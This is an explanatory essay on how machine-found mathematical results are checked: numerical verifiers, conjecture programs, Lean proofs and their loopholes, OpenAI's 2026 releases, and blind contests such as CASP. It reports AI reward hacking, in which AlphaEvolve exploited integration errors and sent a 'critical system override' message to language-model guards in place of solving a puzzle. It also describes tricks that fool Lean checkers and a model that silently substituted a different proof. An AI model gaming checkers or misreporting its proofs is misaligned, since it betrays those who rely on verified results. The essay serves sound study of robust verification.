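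Most problems have no exact method to compare results with. The exact kissing number in 11 dimensions, for example, is unknown. It is at least 593, because somebody has found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that touch a central one without overlapping, and a separate proof shows it is at most 868. In another problem, about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584, and mathematicians soon raised it to 1.173077 with methods closer to the original ones.

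Developers now test new models on problems of this kind because nobody has to read the answers. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a collection of problems whose answers are hard to find but easy for a program to check without a formal proof.

### Searches that exploit the checker

A search keeps whatever scores highest, so it is likely to find any flaw in the scoring routine. If the routine wrongly passes one candidate in a million, it will rarely mislead someone testing ten ideas by hand, but a search that tries millions of candidates will probably find one that was wrongly passed and then build on it.

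This happened on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, which was to find a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. It repeatedly produced highly irregular functions with impossibly high scores. As a simple example, a program that estimates an integral from 1,000 sample points would give 1 for a function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else, though the true integral is 0. Georgiev and colleagues could tell that the high scores were errors rather than discoveries because an earlier theorem had shown that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411.

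Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step width, which leave far less room for this trick. For another problem they wrote two checkers, a fast one using ordinary decimal arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one using exact fractions. In the usual computer format for decimals, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and errors that small can give the result of a long calculation the wrong sign.

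Language models make especially weak checkers. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle by questioning three guards, played by cheap language models, some of whom might lie. It soon found a perfect strategy that should have earned $110 every time, but averaged only $83 because the models misunderstood the convoluted questions. The search eventually reached $110 with a program that no longer solved the puzzle and instead sent the guards a message announcing a "critical system override" that ordered them to tell the truth.

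In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the goal is to find the largest object that can be moved round the corners of a corridor. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's sofa at 1.84 and prove that it is at least 1.81. Both figures are above the estimated 1.77 for the best earlier candidate, but later work can safely rely only on the proven bound.

### Programs that propose conjectures

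A computer can endlessly generate true statements about numbers or graphs (networks of points, called vertices, with lines joining some of them), but most of the statements are dull. *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024) calls this the "too-many-statements" problem and describes an influential response, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti. As *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) explains, Graffiti, which dates from 1984, formed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, such as *I* ≤ *J* or *I* + *J* ≤ *K* + *L*. It tested each one on a database of known graphs and proposed those with no counterexample there.

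One of Graffiti's conjectures led to a theorem that links a graph's independence number to its residue. The independence number is the size of the largest set of vertices with no two joined, and is slow to compute for large graphs. The residue is quick to compute from a list of how many neighbours each vertex has. Each step deletes the largest number, *d*, and subtracts 1 from each of the next *d* largest numbers, until only zeros remain. The residue is the number of zeros. For four vertices in a row, the list goes from 2, 2, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 0 and then 0, 0, so the residue is 2. According to *Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021), Favaron, Mahéo and Saclé proved that the independence number is never smaller than the residue. Graffiti had tested this only on the graphs in its database, but the proof covers every graph.

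Later programs use more data. Graffiti.pc computes properties of millions of graphs. TxGraffiti, begun in 2016, fits its conjectures to a table of graphs, as *The Optimist* (2024) describes. To find an upper bound on a property α in terms of another property *f*, it looks for numbers *m* and *b* such that

α ≤ *m* × *f* + *b*

for every graph in the table, while keeping the total gap between the two sides as small as possible. Suppose the table has three graphs, with *f* = 2, 4 and 6 and α = 2, 3 and 5. The best fit is α ≤ 0.75*f* + 0.5, which is exact for the first and last graphs and leaves a gap of 0.5 for the middle one. A fourth graph with *f* = 4 and α = 4 would refute it.

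The program chooses the line to fit the table, so agreement with the table is no evidence that the conjecture is true. The evidence has to come from other graphs. There are about 12 million different graphs with 10 vertices, and about a billion with 11. TxGraffiti's conjectures have still led to several published theorems. Mathematicians can treat its output as a list of statements worth trying to prove, but not as a list of facts.

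### Matching digits by chance

*The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) applies automated conjecturing to fundamental constants such as π and e. The program computes many continued fractions built from simple patterns of whole numbers, and looks for values that agree with a simple expression in the constant. One of its formulas is

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …)))).

Cutting the fraction off after one, two, three, four and five terms gives 3, 2.75, 2.7222, 2.71875 and 2.71833, which approach 2.71828. Mathematicians have since proved this formula, but when the program finds a formula, the only evidence for it is a numerical match.

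Chance alone can produce short matches. If the values of the formulas are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random one agrees with a given constant to 10 digits with probability 10⁻¹⁰. A billion formulas would then give, on average,

10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.1 chance matches.

The number that matters is how many comparisons the program makes. Comparing a million continued fractions with a million expressions takes 10¹² comparisons:

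| Digits that agree | Chance matches in a billion comparisons | Chance matches in 10¹² comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 20 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 10⁻⁴¹ | 10⁻³⁸ |

A 10-digit match from the larger search is therefore very weak evidence until someone computes more digits. If the match still holds at 50 digits, chance is no longer a serious explanation.

Two numbers can be extremely close for a mathematical reason without being equal. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is not a whole number but agrees with one to 12 decimal places. Number theory explains why it comes so close. A long match is a reason to look for an explanation, but only a proof can show that the two numbers are equal.

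### Patterns that eventually fail

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, among the whole numbers from 1 up to any larger number, those with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three and 6 = 2 × 3 has two, while 1 has zero. Up to 10, for example, there are five numbers of each kind. The conjecture holds at every stopping point from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one.

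AlphaEvolve produced a similar false lead. The problem was to find a set of *N* numbers whose pairs have few different sums and few different products. In arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, with *N* close to √*p*, known constructions keep both counts down to about *N*^1.5. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better, which suggested that the exponent could be lowered. Georgiev and colleagues analysed the construction and concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would become negligible for large ones. No feasible experiment could have shown the advantage disappearing, because the relevant correction shrinks only as log log *N* grows, and log log *N* is about 2.3 for these sets and still only 5.4 when *N* is 10¹⁰⁰.

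### Searching for counterexamples

A program can look for a counterexample to a conjecture that *I* ≤ *J* by searching for an object that makes *I* − *J* as large as possible. If *I* − *J* is above zero for that object, the conjecture is false, and checking the object is as easy as checking any other construction. Georgiev and colleagues mention PatternBoost, an earlier machine-learning system that disproved a 30-year-old conjecture.

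Counterexamples are harder to check when they are infinite. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* reports that an OpenAI model disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups. No program can go through the elements of an infinite group one by one, so such a disproof needs a written proof that somebody has to check.

A search that finds nothing is difficult to interpret. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to several well-known conjectures, including Sidorenko's, which concerns how often small patterns must appear in large graphs. How much this counts for depends on how well such searches do when the answer is known, and the study contains two useful tests:

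- **A search that would have succeeded.** Mathematicians once conjectured that a constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality was 1.5. Its true value is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080, enough to refute the old conjecture if it had still been open.
- **A search that fell far short.** The task was to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the sum of every *d*th term, for any *d* and any stopping point, stays between −2 and 2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 without help and 380 after a hint.

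A mathematician who took the second search as evidence that no sequence is longer than 380 would have been badly wrong. Two tests are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a failed search is weak evidence for a conjecture.

A failed search for counterexamples can still be a good reason to re-examine a problem. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which versions of an inequality about polynomials were true, and asked AlphaEvolve to find counterexamples to all the others. For some versions, it found none. They then realized that they had overlooked one of their own conditions, that the roots of the polynomial add up to zero. They conjectured two stronger inequalities, both of which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

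### From many examples to a general statement

Since 2025, mathematicians have also used large searches to suggest conjectures. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve solve hundreds of versions of a problem about random variables at once. The solutions resembled bell curves, which led them to a general formula for how the answer behaves, and they then proved it. Quanta Magazine describes an overnight run on dozens of permutation groups (the ways of shuffling a deck of cards). The resulting program was about 50 lines long, but shrank to about five when the number of cards was a power of 2. By studying the short version, the mathematicians found large higher-dimensional cubes in a structure that people had examined for 50 years without noticing them.

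A program that works on every tested case may still fail on others. In one problem, the goal is to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues scored AlphaEvolve only on grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 36. It found an optimal tiling for all of these, but one program that did so gave inconsistent results for other sizes.

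Kakeya sets show how a general statement can become a theorem. These are sets of points that contain a line in every direction, here in a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime and lines that leave one side come back on the other. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds small Kakeya sets for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning system, derived a formula for their size:

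*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8.

For *p* = 5, this gives 53 of the 125 points, which a computer can confirm by building the set and counting. Agreement for several primes made Georgiev and colleagues more confident in Deep Think's proof, and another program translated the proof into Lean, which confirmed the result for all such primes. In four dimensions, Deep Think gave only an approximate formula, so there was no exact count to compare. The proof was also too hard for the program that writes Lean, so the mathematicians had to read it themselves.

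## Checking proofs by computer

Lean confirmed the three-dimensional Kakeya construction for infinitely many primes. It can check any theorem stated and proved in its language, even if nobody understands the proof. This makes it the most reliable bulk check in the four fields. But Lean checks the formal statement in a file, which may differ from the sentence in a paper that people usually want to rely on. In 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of machine-written results, many with Lean files, and mathematicians had to work out how much those files proved.

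### What Lean does with a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The statement, `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`, means that for any claims P and Q, if "P and Q" holds, then so does "Q and P". Everything after `:=` is the proof object. Lean treats a proof of "P and Q" as a pair, a proof of P followed by a proof of Q. It treats a proof of an implication as a function that turns one proof into another. This function takes the pair `h` and returns its two parts in reverse order.

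A small program called the kernel works out what the function returns and compares that with the statement. If the author had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the function would return a proof of "P and Q" where the statement requires "Q and P", and the kernel would reject the proof.

Proof objects for serious theorems are too long to write by hand, so people use commands called tactics, which do algebra or search for the next step, and Lean expands them into a proof object. The kernel checks the finished object even if a tactic is badly written or a language model guessed every line. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a reader can then trust the proof as long as the kernel has no bugs.

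The kernel accepts any well-formed definition, whether or not it is sensible. A theorem about prime numbers depends on Lean's definition of a prime, which depends on its definition of multiplication, and so on. Authors take most of their definitions from mathlib, a large shared library, but they can also write their own.

### Placeholders, axioms and stricter checkers

An author who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in the gap. Lean then accepts the theorem with a warning, so `theorem t : 1 = 2 := sorry` compiles. An author can also declare any statement an axiom, and a false axiom can make everything provable. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` adds. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any others are worth checking.

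The `sorry` warning has failed at least once. Until Lean 4.20.0, a bug let the search command `apply?` report success without the warning and without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found this in at least three proofs claimed by the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It also warns about `native_decide`, a command that runs a calculation as compiled code instead of passing it through the kernel. The reader then has to trust the whole compiler, and known compiler bugs have produced proofs of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, from which anything can be proved.

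A dishonest file can also add a "proof" of `False` directly to Lean's list of accepted theorems with kernel checking switched off, as an example in *AXLE* (2026) shows. A program called lean4checker catches this by running everything through the kernel again from a clean start. But it does not catch a trick that Rute describes in *A better Lean checker* (2025). One line makes Lean interpret every plus sign between natural numbers as multiplication, after which Lean correctly proves that "1 + 0 = 0".

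Comparator, which the organization that develops Lean maintains, protects against both tricks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of machine provers on open problems, describes how it works. The examiner supplies a trusted copy of the statement, and Comparator compiles this and the submission in separate sandboxes. It accepts the submission only if:

- its statement is identical to the trusted one, as is every definition that the statement depends on;
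- it uses only permitted axioms;
- its proof passes when the kernel checks the whole submission again from the start.

Rute's trick fails the first condition because the submission defines the plus sign differently. The examiner still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox.

### Faults in the kernel

People found several bugs in the kernel in 2026, often with AI's help. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed on 22 July. Triggering it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

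The bug that Lean's developers fixed six days later was worse, because it also got past Comparator. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had used the bug to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The kernel accepted the disproof even though it was worthless. Somebody reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

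One defence is to run a second kernel written by different people. One such kernel, nanoda, does not have the bug that Kumar used, but Kumar showed that one file could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda. A later release of Lean closed three more routes to a proof of `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three using the company's internal models. In another case, nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel, although Lean's developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, would have rejected it.

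These bugs pose little threat to a mathematician checking her own work, since most of them require a deliberately constructed file. They matter more when a machine writes the proof, because a system rewarded whenever Lean accepts its output could learn to produce such a file, just as AlphaEvolve found functions that exploited errors in its numerical integration. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends using patched versions of Lean and the strictest available checks during training as well as testing.

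### Settling 22 million implications

The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao started in 2024, shows how well formal checking can work in bulk. It studied operations that combine two elements of a set into a third, such as addition, and the equations that they may obey. Commutativity is one such law:

*x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*.

The project listed 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, and asked of every ordered pair whether the first law implies the second. That makes

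4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942

questions, and the project answered all of them in Lean. About 37% of the implications are true.

Nobody had to consider 22 million questions separately. To show that one law does not imply another, it is enough to find an operation that obeys the first and breaks the second. For example, let the set contain only 0 and 1, and let *x* ◇ *y* be 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. This operation is commutative, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 0 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 1, so commutativity does not imply the associative law. If an operation obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594, it refutes

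100 × 4,594 = 459,400

implications at once. True implications also combine, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The hardest cases needed new arguments from people.

Contributors also used many programs other than Lean, including automatic provers, and some could have had bugs or bad input. *The Equational Theories Project* notes that Lean can reveal such an error only after someone has translated the result into a formal proof. This check was enough for the project because it did not count an implication as finished until it was in Lean.

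The statements were also easy to check. Unlike the theorems in most collections, all 22 million have the same form, so a reader who understands the definition of the operation and how the laws are written can be confident about what they all mean.

### Machine answers to Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many short enough to state in one line. Thomas Bloom lists them on a website, where "open" means only that he does not know of a solution. OpenAI staff overlooked this in October 2025 when they announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported.

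In early 2026 Google DeepMind measured how often a model's written answers were right. It ran Aletheia, a research system built on its Gemini model, on 700 problems marked open. An AI check removed most of the answers, and experts graded 200 of those that remained:

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
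| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 6.5% |

An answer that passed the AI check was therefore more likely to be wrong than right. Of the 63 correct proofs, 50 (the middle row) did not solve the problem Erdős meant. Some short statements leave out a condition that every specialist would assume, and without it the problem can become trivial. Lean would have rejected the 137 wrong proofs, but it could have accepted these 50 if the formal statement left out the same condition.

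AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean. It solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. Aletheia solved 13 of 700, or 1.9%. Its higher rate of 13 in 200 isn't comparable with AlphaProof Nexus's, since the 200 had already passed a filter. Experts had to read Aletheia's answers to find that 187 were wrong or beside the point, whereas Lean can discard failed proofs without anyone reading them.

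### OpenAI's releases in 2026

OpenAI had reason to add formal proofs to its results. Earlier in the year, it had thought one of its attempts in the First Proof contest was probably correct, then reassessed it after experts criticized it, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026).

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results, each of which settles or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem. They include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result. The computation used to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the company's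 prices. The manuscripts run to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI accepted responsibility for the manuscripts' correctness.

*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* examined the files as they stood on 2 August. The files list no remaining uses of `sorry` in the main results, but they specify Lean 4.32.0, which predates both July kernel fixes. Nothing suggests that the proofs exploit either bug, and anyone can check by running the files on a corrected version of Lean.

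On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's proof concerns "blow-up", in which a flow that starts out smooth becomes infinitely violent within a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model worked for about 88 hours and that formalisation and checking took another 17. The company published a paper, a Lean proof, and a companion result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

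The 722 manuscripts followed on 6 October, grouped into 372 families, from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal reports that most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. One of the three contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

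Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. That is a very poor estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read 722 manuscripts carefully in a day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without Lean files.

Press reports disagree about whether 42% is the share of results that OpenAI formalised or the share that it did not. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from 29 November, attributes the figure to the repository and applies it to the main results that have a Lean proof. This fits the other evidence. Sutherland says more than half of the proofs lack one, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the manuscripts, also found that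 most had none. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said about 50% were published without full verification. If each family has one main result, 42% is about 156 of the 372.

Formal proofs probably cover some subjects better than others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who works on number theory in Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

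**Late October and November.** On 26 October the company announced three more results, and handled each differently:

| Claim | What OpenAI released at first |
|---|---|
| Sogge's local smoothing conjecture about waves, which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | The manuscript, for anyone to study |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, is false | The manuscript and Lean files, with a group of experts to explain them |
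| Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically consistent | Nothing until a committee of five physicists had examined it |

The day after the announcement, Popular AI (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that outside mathematicians were still examining the second result.

The third covers half of another million-dollar problem. The other half, the mass gap, remains open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that on 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied with the proof. Its members had checked that the formal theorem corresponded to the problem, and they published the Lean proof, which is about a million lines of code. They had not released the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

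### Does the formal theorem match the claim?

Lean's acceptance of a file shows only that the formal theorem is proved. Someone still has to check whether that theorem matches the claim made for it and whether the written proof is right, because any one of the three can be true while another is false.

Subtraction shows how easily a formal theorem can drift from its intended meaning. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with nothing below 0, and subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. In Lean, therefore,

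3 − 5 = 0

if 3 and 5 are natural numbers. Now consider the claim that if *a* − *b* = 0, then *a* = *b*. This is obviously true in ordinary arithmetic. If the author declares *a* and *b* as natural numbers, though, the Lean version is false, since 3 − 5 = 0 and 3 is not 5. The kernel would correctly accept a disproof. The mismatch can also make a false claim provable. For instance, Lean can prove that *a* − *b* is never less than 0. Declaring the numbers as integers, which include negative numbers, prevents both errors.

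An experienced reader will spot this in a one-line statement, but may miss it in a theorem that depends on dozens of new definitions. Autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, makes the problem more common because the same system often writes both the definitions and the proof, and a slightly wrong definition can make the proof much easier.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents translated part of the proof of a major theorem in quantum computing into Lean. At one stage, the project had only one gap, marked `sorry`, and looked nearly finished, but some of the formal statements did not match the paper. In one, an equation that needed an argument in the paper was true by definition. When the team restored the proper statements, the number of gaps rose from one to ten. They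 closed the last gap on 23 May, after adding a condition to the main theorem requiring a certain number to be positive. Some other mismatches came from mistakes in the paper, so human supervisors had to decide in each case whether to change the paper or the Lean code.

A count of zero for `sorry`, as in OpenAI's August files, is therefore good evidence that the formal theorems are proved, but not that they state the intended results. Checking a statement takes much less work than checking its proof. The Yang–Mills committee could judge what its theorem meant from the statement and the definitions behind it, without following a million lines of code. But each statement needs a reader who knows the subject, and the October release covers too many branches of mathematics for one person to check them all.

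Even people who build tests for machine provers may not guarantee that the problems are stated correctly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a collection of 68 formal problems. Fifty came from a public library that Google maintains, and Epoch had an AI system translate the other 18. Epoch says that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

### Is the written proof right?

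A Lean proof can establish exactly the claimed theorem and still leave open whether the paper's proof works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1,

which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a wrong proof of this fact and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The wrong proof factorizes the polynomial as

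(*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²

and asserts that both factors are non-negative. At *x* = 0 this expression equals −1, while *p*(0) is 1, so the factorization is wrong. The chatbot returned a Lean proof based on the correct one,

(*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1),

in which the square cannot be negative and *x* + 1 is not negative for the allowed values. Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken, although the theorem is true.

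Bastounis and colleagues explain why this happens. An autoformalisation system typically uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem. Nothing in this process tests whether the code still follows the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step solves an equation of the form *Nφ* = *F*, where *F* is a known function on a square whose opposite edges are joined, and *N* measures how fast *φ* changes in a fixed direction. This step requires a bound on the size of *φ* and its first *m* derivatives. According to the paper, knowing the size of *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives is enough. The closest Lean theorem requires the first *m* + 5 derivatives.

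To see where the four comes from, write *F* as a sum of waves, each with a frequency *k* given by two whole numbers. Solving the equation can make a wave larger by a factor of about |*k*|, which uses up one derivative. The other three make the waves shrink like 1/|*k*|³. About *r* of the frequencies have a size close to *r*, so their total contribution is about

*r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*²,

and the sum of 1/*r*² over all *r* is finite. With only three extra derivatives, the terms would shrink like 1/*r*, and that sum is infinite. The Lean proof uses a lemma in which the waves shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴, so it needs a fifth.

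This difference is small because *F* is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order, so the fifth exists whenever the proof needs it. But Lean has verified a weaker estimate than the one printed in the paper.

The second mismatch is larger. The paper proves a limit on the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region, using a formula that involves one measure of the flow. The corresponding Lean theorem gives a different formula, which also depends on how sharply the velocity changes, and is proved by a different method. Neither formula follows directly from the other.

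Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the Navier–Stokes theorem, but argue that it does not verify the paper, which therefore needs the same scrutiny from mathematicians as any other. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. This is compatible with the criticism, because if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one.

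They also prove more generally that faithfully translating mathematical text is harder than any problem a computer can solve, because no program can resolve every possible ambiguity. This worst-case result rules out a program that always translates correctly, but a mathematician can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as they did themselves.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's written proofs contain errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions held after revision. The examples are on the tool's own website, so they may well be its best results.

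Another of its examples shows how unreliable an AI referee can be. A mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a conjecture in algebra. OSVerify found a major error, GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the repaired proof. Three reviews that find no errors are weaker evidence than they seem if the reviewing systems tend to miss the same errors.

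The three questions have different answers for different results:

| Result | Is the formal theorem proved? | Does it match the claim? | Is the written proof right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 + 0 = 0", with addition redefined | Yes | No | There is none |
| The cubic polynomial | Yes | Yes | No |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | Yes, in Hansen's view | Lean does not show it |
| Yang–Mills existence | Yes | Yes, in the committee's view | The committee does not claim to understand it fully |
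| An October manuscript without a Lean file | There is none | Does not apply | Only a reader can tell |

Which answers matter depends on how a reader will use the result. A mathematician who needs only the theorem as a step in her own work can rely on the Lean proof without reading the paper, once somebody competent has compared the formal statement with the claim. If she wants to use the estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives in a different problem, the Lean proof doesn't help, and she has to check the paper's argument herself. Many readers will want to reuse the argument in this way, because mathematicians often value a proof more for its methods than for its theorem.

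## Prediction contests with hidden answers

Lean can check only formalised proofs, and reading hundreds of manuscripts carefully takes too long. Researchers can instead test a system on problems whose answers it cannot have seen, and use how often it is right as a guide to the outputs nobody has examined. Structural biologists have run such contests since 1994, and geneticists, chemists and mathematicians now have their own.

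### What hiding the answers rules out

A blind test needs cases whose answers exist but are unpublished, a deadline, assessors who are not competing, and a scoring rule fixed in advance. These conditions stop developers from training on the answers, adjusting a system until its score rises, or choosing the measure on which it scores best. On a public benchmark such as Matbench Discovery, developers can train on the answers or adjust a system to raise its score without meaning to.

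The cases in these contests are always ones that an experimenter or a mathematician has managed to settle, because somebody has to know each answer. Hiding the answers from the contestants doesn't make the cases representative.

Blind tests also tend to be small. A system that solves 7 problems out of 10 could have a long-run success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%, even if the ten are a random sample. The winner's score is partly luck as well. Suppose 20 equally good systems each have a 50% chance on every problem and succeed or fail independently. Any one of them has a 5.5% chance of solving eight or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

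1 − 0.945²⁰ = 68%.

### CASP

The model for these contests is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which takes place every two years. Its organisers find laboratories that are about to solve a protein's structure and give predictors the protein's amino-acid sequence. Once the experimental coordinates arrive, independent assessors compare them with the predictions.

The best-known score, GDT_TS, averages the percentages of Cα atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions when the predicted and true structures are overlaid. If those percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84 out of 100.

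In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 Å over 87 protein domains, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best entry. Outside laboratories held the structures, so this result did not depend on Google DeepMind keeping its own training and test data separate.

CASP provides less evidence about proteins that experimenters avoid or fail to solve. Many of the low-pLDDT regions in human proteins also have no fixed shape to compare with a prediction. A good CASP score is therefore strong evidence that a method is accurate on well-folded domains, but weak evidence that it is accurate on the rest of the AlphaFold Database.

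The contest has since moved on to harder targets. In its call for CASP17 targets, CASP describes an enormous improvement on protein complexes in 2022, followed by signs of a plateau in some key areas in 2024. RNA was one of the weak areas in 2024. No prediction of a natural RNA with a previously unseen structure reached a TM-score of 0.8, and the best groups still relied on human experts. Predictors did better at placing drug-like molecules in proteins than at ranking how tightly those molecules bind. Giving predictors the experimental structures did not improve the rankings, which suggests that a correct structure is not enough to predict binding strength.

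CASP17's prediction season was over by 11 September 2026, according to CASP (2026). More than 100 research centres had submitted tens of thousands of models, and the assessors planned to publish their results on 29 November, the day before the conference.

CASP has a strong reputation, but its funding has been less secure. The US National Institutes of Health grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists an award of $638,990 for fiscal 2023 and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025. Science magazine reported in the summer of 2025 that the money was running out, but CASP17 still went ahead.

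**CAMEO** avoids the two-year wait by running weekly. Each weekend the Protein Data Bank publishes the sequences of structures it will release a few days later. CAMEO sends a selection, typically around 20, to automatic prediction servers, and its software scores their answers when the structures come out. This adds up to hundreds of targets a year. Many new structures resemble old ones, though, so a high average score can hide poor results on unfamiliar folds.

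### CAGI and newly classified variants

For genetic variants, the main contest is the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI). In some of its challenges, teams predict laboratory measurements that the experimenters have not yet published, such as how different amino-acid changes affect an enzyme's activity. Others use clinical data. In one of these, teams received the genomes and symptoms of patients with rare diseases and had to identify the variants responsible.

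The challenge closest to everyday use asks teams to score every human missense variant that a single-letter DNA change can cause. The organisers then wait for laboratories to classify some of them. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* (Rastogi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) assessed the round that closed in October 2021, using 6,103 pathogenic and 4,353 benign variants that entered ClinVar or another database, HGMD, over the following year and a half. To reduce leakage, it excluded variants at the same protein position as a previously classified variant.

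Only 12 of the 60 predictors tested were contest entries. The others had come out before the deadline or had not trained on later classifications. For one of them, VARITY, the assurance about training data came from its developers, which is weaker protection than a sealed submission.

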